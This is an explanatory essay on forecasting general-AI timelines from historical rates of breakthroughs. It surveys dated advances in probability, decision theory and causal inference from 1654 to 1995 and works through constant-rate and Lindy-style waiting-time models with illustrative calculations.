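# Historical rates of theoretical breakthroughs and what they imply for AI timelines

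## How counting breakthroughs becomes a forecast

Some forecasts of general AI start from a count of missing ideas. General AI (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. An AI timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive, usually a probability for each future year. Many forecasters make timelines by extrapolating computing power and spending. Those who count breakthroughs estimate how many fundamental advances are still missing, use history to estimate how often advances of that size arrive, and combine the two numbers into a date.

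One source for such a rate is the history of probability theory, decision theory and causal inference. All three are foundational theories, meaning general mathematical accounts of reasoning or choice, and historians can date their main advances.

The forecast depends heavily on how AGI is defined. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* defines it as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs that appear. The forecasting team Samotsvety, whose numbers appear in a review of AI timelines by the research group Epoch AI, used a conversational test in which the machine must pass for human against a person from the top 5% who can consult experts. A system might meet one of these definitions years before the other, and an easier target presumably requires fewer further breakthroughs.

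A breakthrough is an advance large enough to change how a field frames its problems, though each author sets that threshold differently. An insight may be much smaller. It is a new idea that improves what people can do without more resources, such as a method that gets better results from the same computer chip.

### Hanson's question

The argument appeared in a blog's comment thread in December 2008. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) of the Singularity Institute, a small organisation concerned with the future of AI, had criticised attempts to build AI without understanding intelligence. These included running neural networks on a supercomputer as fast as the brain, typing in a huge stock of common-sense facts, scanning a brain in enough detail to copy it, and evolving intelligence by brute force. Yudkowsky granted that the last two would eventually work with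 enough resources, but pointed out that chemistry had once been mysterious too, and that the work became much easier once scientists understood it.

Robin Hanson, an economist who was then debating Yudkowsky about how AI would develop, replied in the comments. The book that collects their debate reprints the reply under Hanson's name. Hanson wrote that some systems are just a mass of details, and that to master them you have to master the details. Hanson argued that anyone whose hopes for AI depend on powerful future insights has to ask how often such insights occur and how many we would need, and added, "The track record so far doesn't look especially encouraging."

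Yudkowsky answered that Hanson had conflated separate questions. One is whether compact insights into intelligence exist. Another is whether people are likely to find them in a reasonable time, and how large a group that would take. Yudkowsky wanted to settle them in that order.

Neither Hanson nor those who disagreed gave figures for the track record, and nobody else in the thread counted past advances. One commenter offered a date, a soft upper bound in the 2070s, based on how long brain scanning would take if science kept its current pace. Another expected insight to matter much less than parameter tweaking that nobody fully understands.

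Yudkowsky was right that the first question is whether there are compact insights left to find, since otherwise there is nothing to count. Hanson had doubted their importance for at least a decade. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, quoted Hanson's argument that if a half dozen big insights explained most AI progress, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. That was far from true, so Hanson concluded that many little insights mattered, which take years of reading and experience to accumulate. His conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a short theory can still take years to learn to apply. But his argument does identify an assumption behind every breakthrough count, which is that progress comes in pieces large enough to name. The essay *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*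 suggests that people may instead reach AGI by a long slow grind, then look back for the key insights and find none.

### The three inputs

If the missing breakthroughs can be counted, Hanson's questions ask for two inputs to the forecast, how many are missing and how often they arrive. A forecaster also has to decide whether each breakthrough speeds up or delays the next.

To estimate how many breakthroughs are still needed, people tend to list unsolved problems. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. The post gives no rate for solving them, on the grounds that progress in basic science is hard to predict. The number of breakthroughs needed may also differ from the number of problems, because one idea might solve both continual learning and data efficiency,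 while reliability might need several.

Calculating the rate means dividing the number of past breakthroughs by a period of time, and both involve choices. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Scott Alexander, 2026) lists landmarks in the development of the large language model (LLM), the kind of neural network, trained on large amounts of text, that underlies most current AI systems. After the neural networks of the 1950s, the landmarks date from 1967, 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024, with gaps of 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. They seem to be coming faster, which an average over the whole period would hide.

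Breakthroughs may not be equal in size, so a count of them can show acceleration while knowledge grows more slowly. A comment under the post *Question 5* gives an invented example in which breakthroughs arrive at times 1, 3/2, 11/6, 25/12 and 137/60. The gaps shrink from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 and so on, so a chart of breakthroughs shows acceleration. But each discovery adds only half as much knowledge as the last. The fifth adds a sixteenth of what the first did, after a fifth of the wait, so knowledge is accumulating at less than a third of its original speed. Whether the chart then shows a plateau or continued acceleration depends on whether the chartist counts the next discovery, worth 1/32 of the first, as a breakthrough. The same problem arises when each discovery is only 1% smaller than the last, but it is harder to notice.

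The forecast date depends heavily on whether breakthroughs speed up or slow down. Suppose three breakthroughs are missing and the first will take 14 years on average. All three will take an average of 24.5 years if each one halves the expected wait for the next, but 98 years if each one doubles it because researchers found the easy ideas first.

### Why probability, decision theory and causal inference

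These fields serve as a yardstick because together they cover much of what a mind has to do: form beliefs, make choices, and predict the results of its actions.

When a patient tests positive for a disease, a doctor can use Bayes' rule, from probability theory, to revise the probability that the patient is ill. The new probability equals the old one multiplied by the chance of a positive test if the patient is ill, divided by the overall chance of a positive test. Decision theory covers the choice of treatment. In its standard form, expected utility theory, the doctor multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each treatment, and picks the treatment with the highest total.

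To do that, the doctor needs to know what each treatment would cause, and ordinary statistics can mislead. Patients on a certain drug may die more often than others because doctors give it to the sickest. Causal inference separates the death rate among patients who take the drug from the risk of death this patient would face if the doctor prescribed it. A machine that could do all of this well, in any domain, would be close to general AI, at least in theory. The yardstick rests on the idea that any missing pieces of that ability may be about as hard to find as the pieces people already have.

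Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this too, a day before their exchange on insights. Yudkowsky held that a first AI would need Bayes' rule, causal graphs and modus ponens (the step from "if A then B" and "A" to "B"). A system must update on evidence as Bayes' rule describes, but it need not store the rule as a sentence. Hanson was happy to include such things if programmers could do it cleanly, but doubted that they would help much. He thought an AI would also have to inherit large chunks of the knowledge humans have accumulated. If so, a forecaster could predict the next theory of reasoning perfectly and still learn little about when general AI will arrive.

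For some time, people have discussed using these theories to estimate what remains. Issawiki's *List of breakthroughs plausibly needed for AGI* suggests estimating how many insights an AGI requires by looking at Judea Pearl's work on causality and an encyclopedia of the cognitive sciences, but it doesn't give an estimate.

### The constant-rate model

In the simplest model, breakthroughs arrive independently at a constant average rate of r per year, and general AI arrives with the k-th one from now. The average wait is then k/r years. For example, if three breakthroughs are missing and one arrives every 14 years on average, the average wait is 42 years.

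An average says little about the chance of an early arrival. For that the forecaster needs the Erlang distribution, which describes the wait for the k-th event under exactly these assumptions. The probability that general AI arrives within t years is

P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−rt) × [1 + rt + (rt)²/2! + … + (rt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

In the formula, rt is the expected number of breakthroughs in t years. The terms in the bracket, each multiplied by e^(−rt), are the probabilities of exactly 0, 1, and so on up to k − 1 breakthroughs. Subtracting their sum from 1 gives the probability of getting at least the k breakthroughs needed.

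If three breakthroughs are missing, the rate is one per 14 years and the horizon is 20 years, then rt is 20/14, or about 1.43. The chance of no breakthrough in those 20 years is 24.0%, of exactly one 34.2%, and of exactly two 24.5%, which leaves about 17% for three or more. The wait for the third breakthrough could vary widely, with a one-in-ten chance that it comes within about 15 years and a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than about 75.

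Now suppose the rate is one breakthrough per 67 years. This is plausible, because starting the count a few centuries earlier can produce a much lower rate for the same field. The average wait for three breakthroughs rises to 201 years, and the chance of getting all three within 20 years drops to about 0.4%. If only one breakthrough is missing and the faster rate holds, the chance of getting it within 20 years is about 76%.

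| Breakthroughs missing | Chance within 20 years at one per 14 years | Chance within 20 years at one per 67 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 26% |
| 2 | 42% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 17% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 0.4% | under 0.001% |

These figures are illustrative, and they mainly show how sensitive the method is to the number of breakthroughs assumed to be missing. Two forecasters who agree on every date in a field's history could get 76% and 17% if one thinks a single idea is missing and the other thinks three are. Counting each of the six unsolved problems as one breakthrough would give 0.4%, even at the faster rate.

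The formula also treats breakthroughs as interchangeable, but people who say that something is missing usually mean particular things. Suppose general AI needs three specific breakthroughs, and separate groups of researchers work on them at the same time, each with an average wait of 42 years. The combined rate starts at one per 14 years, as before, but falls each time a group succeeds because fewer problems remain. The average wait for all three is 77 years, and the chance of having them all within 20 years is about 5%.

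### When nobody knows the rate

The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Lindy Effect* (2023) that a process with a constant, known rate is memoryless, meaning that the time still to wait does not depend on the time already spent waiting. Thirty years without a breakthrough would not change the forecast of how much longer the next one will take. That is hard to accept for scientific ideas, because nobody knows the true rate, and such a long gap is some evidence that it is low.

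Ord models that ignorance by assuming that the rate is constant but equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum K. For any particular rate r, the chance of still waiting after t years is e^(−rt). Averaged over all the possible rates, the chance is (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt), which for long waits is very nearly 1/(Kt). It therefore falls in proportion to 1/t, far more slowly than an exponential. The chance that a wait that has already lasted a years continues for more than t further years is the value at a + t divided by the value at a. With the long-wait approximation, K cancels and the result is a/(a + t).

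A more general version lets the forecaster start from other beliefs about the rate. A blog post also called *The Lindy Effect* describes those beliefs with a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. If the forecaster starts with almost no idea of the scale of the rate, the chance of waiting more than t further years after a wait of a years comes out as

P(wait > t) = (a/(a + t))^s

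where s is larger when the forecaster's beliefs about the rate are more concentrated. This is a Pareto distribution, the standard heavy-tailed distribution, which leaves substantial probability on very long waits.

Under Lindy's law, which is the case s = 1, something that has lasted a given time has even odds of lasting as long again. The median is the value of t at which a/(a + t) = 1/2, which gives t = a. The 25th percentile, the point by which there is a one-in-four chance that the wait has ended, is the value at which a/(a + t) = 3/4, which gives t = a/3. There is also a one-in-four chance that the wait lasts more than 3a.

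The astrophysicist Richard Gott used this same range at the Berlin Wall in 1969, but reached it by a different argument. He reasoned that a visitor has no grounds for thinking they have come at a special point in the Wall's life. The Wall was then eight years old, so Gott predicted that it would last between 2.66 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. Ord also reports a larger test of Gott's 95% range, which runs from one thirty-ninth of a thing's current age to 39 times that age. Gott applied it to the 44 Broadway plays running on the day the paper on the method appeared, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within the range. The width of the range makes this result less impressive.

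Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, recommends the law as the default under true ignorance, but states it as an average, so that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has. Ord points out that this version is incompatible with the one that uses the median. If the average further wait equals a, then s must be 2, and the median is only about 0.41a. If the median equals a, then s is 1, and the average is infinite because extremely long waits are not rare enough to keep it finite.

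Suppose the last breakthrough in some field came 30 years ago. Under Lindy's law, there is a 25% chance of another within 10 years, a 50% chance within 30, and a 10% chance that the wait exceeds 270. A constant rate with the same 30-year median gives about a 21% chance within 10 years and only a 0.2% chance that the wait exceeds 270. The choice of model therefore has little effect on a forecast for the next decade but a large one over three centuries.

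That holds for a single missing breakthrough. If three are missing and the same unknown rate governs them all, the chance of getting all three within t years under the s = 1 version is (t/(a + t))³. After a 30-year wait, the chance is about 6% for the next 20 years, and the median time to get all three is roughly 115 years.

Ord notes several limits to the rule. Gott's argument assumes we know nothing else about the thing in question, so data on similar cases, such as a dated list of earlier breakthroughs, should change the estimate. The slow decline requires that the true rate could be arbitrarily close to zero; if it certainly exceeds some minimum, very long waits become exponentially unlikely again. The Lindy estimate can also be right on average but still poor. In Ord's example, if you guess each year that a person will live as long again as they already have, half the guesses over their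 lifetime will be too high and half too low, but most will be badly wrong.

### The nearest published forecast

Apparently no published forecast goes from a count of past breakthroughs in probability, decision theory and causal inference to the number still missing and then to a date. The closest is an insight-based model that Epoch AI describes in its review. Its builders listed discoveries they judged at least as significant as the LSTM, a 1990s neural network design for handling sequences, and fitted a straight line to those made since 1945, which makes the rate of discovery constant. The model's other input is how much of the necessary insight researchers already have. Users with no view of their own on this can use a Pareto distribution, which is the source of the heavy tail.

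The result is a 4% chance of transformative or general AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. Epoch AI's staff gave the model only 3% of their total weight among the five explicit models they compared. In their review, they identify the straight-line extrapolation as the key assumption and note that it could make the forecast too early if researchers have already made the easier discoveries, or too late if growing investment in research speeds up discovery.

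## The record in probability, decision theory and causal inference

A forecaster needs a list of dated advances to estimate the historical rate of breakthroughs. The fifteen described here run from an exchange of letters in 1654 to a paper on causal diagrams in 1995. Each made some problem solvable for the first time. Most also relied heavily on earlier work, so choosing a single year for each takes judgement that a table of dates doesn't show.

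### Probability

Suppose two players each stake 32 coins on a game won by the first to take three rounds, but they must stop when one leads two rounds to one. In 1494 the Italian mathematician Luca Pacioli would have divided the 64 coins in proportion to rounds won, which gives the leader about 43. Under that rule, whoever wins the first round of a long game takes everything if the game stops there. Niccolò Tartaglia pointed this out in the next century and proposed another rule, but doubted that any division would prevent legal disputes between the players.

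Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat solved the problem in 1654 by looking at the rounds still to play. Fermat listed the four equally likely ways that the remaining rounds, at most two, could go. The leader wins the game in three of them, and so should get three quarters of the money, or 48 coins. Pascal reached the same answer by working backwards. A leader who wins the next round takes 64 coins, and one who loses it is tied and takes 32, so the fair share now is halfway between. This was one of the first explicit uses of what mathematicians now call expected value. Gerolamo Cardano had counted equally likely cases in the 16th century, but his book on gambling did not appear until 1663. Christiaan Huygens's textbook of 1657 spread the new method.

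Counting equally likely cases gives the probabilities for dice, but nobody can list such cases for a death or a storm. The Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli showed how to estimate these probabilities from data. He proved the first version of the law of large numbers, which says that over enough independent trials, the observed frequency of an event will very probably be close to its true probability. He also calculated how many trials were enough. If an urn holds 30 white pebbles and 20 black ones, 25,550 draws give odds of at least 1,000 to 1 that the share of white draws falls between 58% and 62%. Bernoulli had the proof by 1689, but died in 1705 with his book unfinished, and his nephew published it in 1713.

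Bernoulli's theorem predicts an event's frequency from its known probability, but someone with data has to infer the probability from the frequency. The English minister Thomas Bayes solved this reverse problem in *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* by imagining a ball thrown onto a level table. The ball's resting place marks a line that an observer cannot see. The observer learns only how many further balls stop on one side of the line. Because the first ball was equally likely to stop anywhere, every position of the line starts out equally probable. If k of n further balls stop on that side, the probability density of p, the unknown chance of a ball stopping there, is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k).

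One example in the published essay is a lottery with an unknown ratio of blanks to prizes. After ten blanks and one prize, the chance that the true ratio lies between 9 to 1 and 11 to 1 is about 7.7%. After 10,000 blanks and 1,000 prizes, it is about 97%. Bayes's friend Richard Price, who sent the essay to the Royal Society, wrote that he knew of nobody who had solved the problem before. Bayes worried that not everyone would accept equal starting chances for an event they knew nothing about, and statisticians have argued about that assumption ever since.

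Pierre-Simon Laplace reached the same method in France, apparently on his own. In *Bayes*, a chapter of an 1865 history of probability, Todhunter credits Bayes with beginning the investigation and Laplace with stating the general principle in its lasting form. Laplace's version applies to any set of possible causes. He used it on births, court verdicts and the masses of planets, and offered odds of 11,000 to 1 that his figure for the mass of Saturn was within 1% of the truth. He published the principle in 1774, though his contribution is usually dated to 1812, when his great treatise appeared.

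The next advance on the list came over a century later. Mathematicians still defined probability as the share of equally likely cases, and problems with this definition were emerging. In 1889 Joseph Bertrand asked for the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on how one picks the chord. The definition also worked poorly for infinitely many outcomes, such as all possible endless series of coin tosses.

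The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov dealt with this in 1933 in a short book, the *Grundbegriffe*. He replaced the definition with a list of rules that any probabilities must obey. Each event gets a number that is zero or more, and the event that includes every possible outcome gets 1. If two events cannot both happen, the probability of one or the other is the sum of their probabilities. A further rule extends this addition to infinite sequences of such events. Any assignment of numbers that follows these rules is a probability, whether or not it is based on equally likely cases.

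Hardly any of the mathematics in Kolmogorov's *Grundbegriffe* was new. Shafer and Vovk (2006), in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, trace the infinite addition rule to Émile Borel, who brought it into probability in 1909. They find the book's theorem on infinite collections of variables, in essence, in a 1919 paper by Percy Daniell, and the mathematics behind its treatment of conditional probability in the work of Otton Nikodym. Kolmogorov had sketched the core of the system in the late 1920s. The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet said in 1937 that all the pieces had been available since 1909, and that Kolmogorov's achievement was to put them together and declare that nothing more was needed. Shafer and Vovk largely agree, and call the book a synthesis and a manual, but they add that more was needed because its account of conditional probability was too weak for the growing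 theory of random processes.

Twenty-four years of smaller steps led up to perhaps the most famous date in modern probability. That history fits Hanson's picture of progress through many small insights at least as well as it fits a count of big ones.

Kolmogorov's axioms leave open what a probability is. For the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti it was a person's degree of belief, which raised a difficulty. If probabilities exist only in people's heads, it's odd to speak of a coin's unknown true probability of landing heads, as Bayes's method seems to require. De Finetti showed that believers of his kind could use the method anyway. They need only judge that the order of the results doesn't matter, so that head-head-tail is exactly as likely as tail-head-head. If that holds for a sequence that could go on forever, the probability of any particular series with k heads in n tosses must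 have the form

P = ∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) dF(θ)

where θ runs from 0 to 1 and F is a probability distribution over its values. These people will therefore bet exactly as if the coin had an unknown chance θ of landing heads and F described their beliefs about it. Serafino (2016), in *On the de Finetti's representation theorem*, gives a case where the judgement would be a mistake. A footballer practising penalties improves, so three misses followed by two goals is more likely than two goals followed by three misses.

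The list dates this to 1937, when de Finetti published a long account in French. *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics* (Cifarelli and Regazzini, 1996) places the basic work in his years at the Italian statistics institute, which he left in 1931.

Bayes's rule also requires starting probabilities, and neither Bayes nor de Finetti had a general way to choose them. Ray Solomonoff proposed one that gives simpler explanations higher starting probabilities. He represented each explanation as a computer program that prints the data. In the modern version, a program n binary digits long gets weight 2^(−n), so each extra digit halves the weight. The starting probability M(x) of a sequence x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x, and the predicted probability that y comes next is M(xy)/M(x).

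Solomonoff later proved that if any computable process generates the data, the expected squared errors of these predictions add up to a finite total, however long the sequence. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, illustrate this with a sequence that alternates binary digits of π with random ones. The method eventually predicts the digits of π almost perfectly and gives even odds on the random ones. However, no computer can calculate M exactly. Solomonoff drew on Alan Turing's model of a universal computer and on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose lectures he had attended. He set out the idea in a report of November 1960, but it is usually dated to his later journal paper. That paper, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964), includes a warning that it contains few rigorous results.

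### Decision theory

In 1713 Nicolas Bernoulli, the nephew who published Jacob's book, described a problem with choosing between gambles by expected value, a rule that had seemed sufficient until then. In the usual version, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays the player 1 ducat if that happens on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds half a ducat to the expected value, so the total is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay much to play.

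In 1738 his cousin Daniel Bernoulli argued that people should average the usefulness of money to them, which economists now call utility. He assumed that an extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. If utility grows as the logarithm of wealth, as he proposed, the game is worth 2 ducats to someone who owns nothing and about 6 to someone who owns 1,000. Bernoulli acknowledged that Gabriel Cramer had suggested a similar answer in a letter of 1728.

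That left open how to measure utility and why anyone should maximise its average. Frank Ramsey, a young Cambridge philosopher, took up both questions in *Truth and Probability*. He thought people's choices reveal both how strongly they believe things and how much they want them, but the two are hard to tell apart. If I turn down a bet on rain, I may doubt that it will rain or care little about the prize. To separate them, he first looked for a statement whose truth a person doesn't care about and which they consider as likely as not. Bets on that statement show which differences in value are equal, and so give a scale of utility. Given that scale, the odds a person accepts on anything else measure their belief in it. Ramsey also showed that beliefs which break the laws of probability expose a person to a set of bets that lose money whatever happens. He wrote the essay in 1926 and died in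 1930, aged 26, a year before it was published.

John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, gave the argument for expected utility that convinced economists. Many economists at the time thought utility could only rank outcomes. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), they stated a few conditions on preferences between gambles with known probabilities. In the modern form, a person can compare any two gambles and has no circular preferences. A small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed. And someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. Anyone who meets these conditions acts as if they assign a number to each outcome and maximise its expected value. The numbers can be found by setting the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. If a patient is indifferent between living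 with a bad knee and an operation with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst, the bad knee has utility 0.8. The full proof appeared in the second edition, in 1947.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory starts with known probabilities, as in roulette. Leonard Savage, an American statistician, removed that requirement in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He showed that if a person's preferences among actions with uncertain results satisfy his axioms, those preferences determine both a set of probabilities and a utility scale. Under his best-known axiom, a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the coming election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, should buy it without knowing the winner. Savage built openly on their work and on that of Ramsey and de Finetti. By then the French economist Maurice Allais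 had already devised a problem in which many people, including Savage when he first saw it, make choices that violate the theory.

It is hard to say how many breakthroughs these works represent. Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" contains the main idea of *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) and a good part of the utility theory in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), though without full proofs. One could reasonably count the three works as one advance that took 28 years to complete, or as three advances.

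### Causal inference

Around 1920 the leading statisticians had good measures of correlation but little interest in causes. Sewall Wright, a geneticist at the US Department of Agriculture, needed to study causes because he wanted to know how far heredity explained the coat patterns of guinea pigs. He drew a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and gave each arrow a number for the strength of the influence. To calculate the correlation between two traits, he multiplied the numbers along each route connecting them in the diagram, then added the results. With enough measured correlations, he could solve for the strengths. In an ordinary stock of guinea pigs, heredity accounted for about 42% of the variation in white fur. In a highly inbred family, where the animals were genetically almost alike, it accounted for about 3%. Wright published the guinea-pig results in 1920 and the general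 method in 1921.

Wright's method could not discover which variables caused which, so he had to supply the causal arrows from his knowledge of biology, as he acknowledged. The method also assumed that effects were linear and additive.

Donald Rubin defined a causal effect in 1974 without assuming linear relationships. Each patient has two possible outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0), but researchers can observe only one of the two outcomes. If doctors assign treatment at random, the two groups are alike on average, so the difference between their average results estimates the average effect. Without random assignment, researchers must assume that among patients with the same recorded characteristics, who received the treatment was unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. Jerzy Neyman had used the same paired outcomes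 for field experiments in 1923, but he wrote in Polish, and an English translation appeared only in 1990. Rubin mainly extended the approach to data from outside experiments.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl came to the subject from AI. A full table of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion entries. In *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988), Pearl showed how to replace such a table with a network in which each fact depends directly on only a few others. If none depends directly on more than three, 240 numbers are enough. He also gave ways to update the whole network on new evidence by passing the results of calculations between neighbouring facts.

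A network of this kind represents what to believe after observing something, but not necessarily what would happen if someone intervened. Pearl's 1995 paper *Causal Diagrams for Empirical Research* dealt with interventions. The notation do(x) means that someone sets a variable to x from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. The paper gives three rules for turning expressions that contain do(x) into ones that researchers can estimate from observation alone. In the simplest case, where Z covers everything that influences both the treatment and the result, the answer is

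P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z)

with the sum taken over the values of Z.

In an invented example, half of all patients are severely ill, and doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The drug lowers the death rate from 50% to 40% among severe patients and from 10% to 5% among mild ones. But 33% of all patients who took the drug died, against 18% of those who didn't, so the drug looks deadly. The formula weights severe and mild cases equally, as in the whole population, and gives a death rate of 22.5% if everyone takes the drug and 30% if nobody does.

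In 2006 two groups proved that Pearl's three rules are complete, meaning that any causal effect that can be worked out from a given diagram and observational data can be derived with them. Epidemiologists use the diagrams widely, while many economists still prefer Rubin's approach.

The usual lists of advances in this field leave out at least one that probably belongs there, the randomised experiment, which Ronald Fisher developed in the 1920s and 1930s. It has settled more causal questions in practice than any of the methods above.

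### Candidates since 2000

The best-known recent candidates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues posted *Logical Induction* in 2016. They were addressing the problem that ordinary probability theory requires a reasoner to be certain of every provable statement at once. Someone who has not calculated a distant digit of π would sensibly give each possible value a 10% chance, but under Kolmogorov's axioms, applied to mathematics, the correct digit must have a probability of 100%.

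Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true. They require that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. They describe an algorithm that meets this requirement and prove that its prices come to conform to the laws of logic and often reflect patterns well before a proof is available. The work clearly draws on de Finetti's bets and Solomonoff's programs. Its main weakness, shared with Solomonoff's method, is that nobody could run the algorithm on a problem of useful size.

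Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, is about choices that others can predict. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to leave behind a second box, which holds a thousand. Causal decision theory, the view many philosophers hold, recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can no longer change what is inside. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor in effect ran the same decision procedure you are running, so you should choose as if you were deciding what that procedure outputs everywhere, and take one box. Applying their theory requires working out what would follow if a fixed calculation had a different result, and they admit that they have no general account of that. The philosophers Wolfgang Schwarz and William MacAskill have criticised the theory at length, partly on this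 point.

Neither proposal has nearly the standing of Kolmogorov's or Savage's work in its field. Logical induction has admirers among AI alignment researchers and some readers in logic and philosophy, but probability courses do not usually teach it. Soares and Benjamin Levinstein published a defence of functional decision theory in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020, but the older argument over Newcomb's problem was still unsettled. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers that year, 39% favoured taking two boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

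A less discussed candidate may have done better, though few would rank it with Bayes's work yet. In 2001, Shafer and Vovk proposed rebuilding probability on betting games instead of Kolmogorov's measures. Few people took much notice for years, but since about 2019 statisticians have developed the idea into a family of tests. These tests measure the evidence against a hypothesis by the money someone would have made betting against it. Researchers can check the results as often as they like while data arrive without invalidating the test.

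### The two lists and their averages

The strict list keeps six of the fifteen advances. The table also gives, for most of them, another year that a historian could defend.

| Year used | Advance | Another defensible year | On the strict list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1654 | Pascal and Fermat: expected value | 1657, Huygens's textbook | Yes |
| 1713 | Jacob Bernoulli: law of large numbers | 1689, proof complete | |
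| 1738 | Daniel Bernoulli: utility | 1728, Cramer's letter | |
| 1763 | Bayes: from frequencies to probabilities | 1749, earliest notes | Yes |
| 1812 | Laplace: general method for causes | 1774, first paper | |
| 1921 | Wright: path diagrams | 1920, guinea-pig paper | |
| 1926 | Ramsey: belief and desire from choices | 1931, publication | |
| 1933 | Kolmogorov: axioms of probability | 1909, Borel's addition rule | Yes |
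| 1937 | De Finetti: beliefs about repeated events | 1931, basic work done | |
| 1944 | Von Neumann and Morgenstern: expected utility | 1947, full proof | Yes |
| 1954 | Savage: probability and utility together | | Yes |
| 1964 | Solomonoff: universal starting probabilities | 1960, report | |
| 1974 | Rubin: causal effects outside experiments | 1923, Neyman's notation | |
| 1988 | Pearl: probability networks | 1982, first algorithm | Yes |
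| 1995 | Pearl: rules for interventions | 1994, conference paper | |

The dating is inconsistent. Ramsey's year is when he wrote his work, while Jacob Bernoulli's is when his was published, 24 years after the proof. Pearl's place on the strict list is also debatable, because his 1988 book is mostly about belief and his rules for causal reasoning came later.

The averages below are illustrations.

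| List and period | Years covered | Gaps | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, 1654–1988 | 334 | 5 | 67 years |
| Strict, 1933–1988 | 55 | 3 | 18 years |
| Full, 1654–1995 | 341 | 14 | 24 years |
| Full, 1921–1995 | 74 | 9 | 8 years |

The four breakthroughs on the strict list since 1933 came an average of 18 years apart. This is the 55 years divided by the three gaps between breakthroughs, because the period starts with Kolmogorov's book and includes none of the wait for it. Dividing by four instead gives 14 years, which is too short. If three breakthroughs are missing, that error raises the constant-rate model's chance of getting them all within 20 years from about 10% to 17%.

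Most of the disputes over dates, however, don't affect the average gap, which is the time from the first date to the last divided by the number of gaps. The dates in between don't enter the calculation, so moving Bayes to 1749 and Kolmogorov to 1909 leaves the average at 67 years. Replacing Pearl's 1988 book with the 1995 paper raises it only to 68. The starting date and the number of entries matter more. Adding Laplace to the strict list lowers the average to 56 years, and dropping Savage instead raises it to 84.

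Adding a recent breakthrough can make the rate look slower. If logical induction joined the strict list, the average gap between entries since 1933 would rise from 18 years to 21, because the average would then include the 28-year gap after 1988. The average covers only gaps between entries, so without a new entry it leaves out the time since 1988. By December 2026 that was 38 years, longer than any gap on the list since 1933.

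A forecaster also has to use the same threshold for past and future breakthroughs. At one per 8 years, three missing breakthroughs take about 25 years on average. But the full list has ten entries since 1921 and the strict list has four, so three missing ideas as large as those on the strict list might correspond to seven or eight on the full one. The average wait would then go back up to about 60 years.

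### How long recognition took

Bayes developed his idea years before it was published. In *The True Title of Bayes's Essay*, Stigler (2013) thinks Bayes began work in 1748 or 1749, probably to answer David Hume's argument against miracles, though the motive is a guess. Notes from 1749 or earlier contain some of the calculations. In 1749 the philosopher David Hartley reported that "an ingenious Friend" had shown him a solution to the inverse problem, and several scholars believe the friend was Bayes. Bayes then set the work aside, possibly because one of his approximations was crude.

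Bayes died in 1761. Price spent much of the next two years preparing the manuscript, had it read to the Royal Society on 23 December 1763, and published it in 1764, in a volume dated 1763. According to *Mr. Bayes and the classics* (2022), Price's covering letter partly defended Bayes's claim to the first proper solution. Price also had copies printed under a much bolder title, *A Method of Calculating the Exact Probability of All Conclusions founded on Induction*, and in 1767 he used the result to argue against Hume.

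Almost nobody else noticed the essay for more than half a century. An 1809 abridgement of the Royal Society's papers dismissed it as too long and intricate to be of practical use, and in 1837 Siméon Denis Poisson misspelled its author's name as "Blayes". Stigler partly blames the essay's dull title in the journal. Bayes became famous only in the twentieth century. Laplace had rediscovered the method by 1774, but for most realistic problems the calculations were too hard to do by hand. Bayesian statistics became a routine tool only after 1990, when Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith showed statisticians how to get the answers by random simulation on a computer. For many uses, the gap between the idea and its application was about 240 years.

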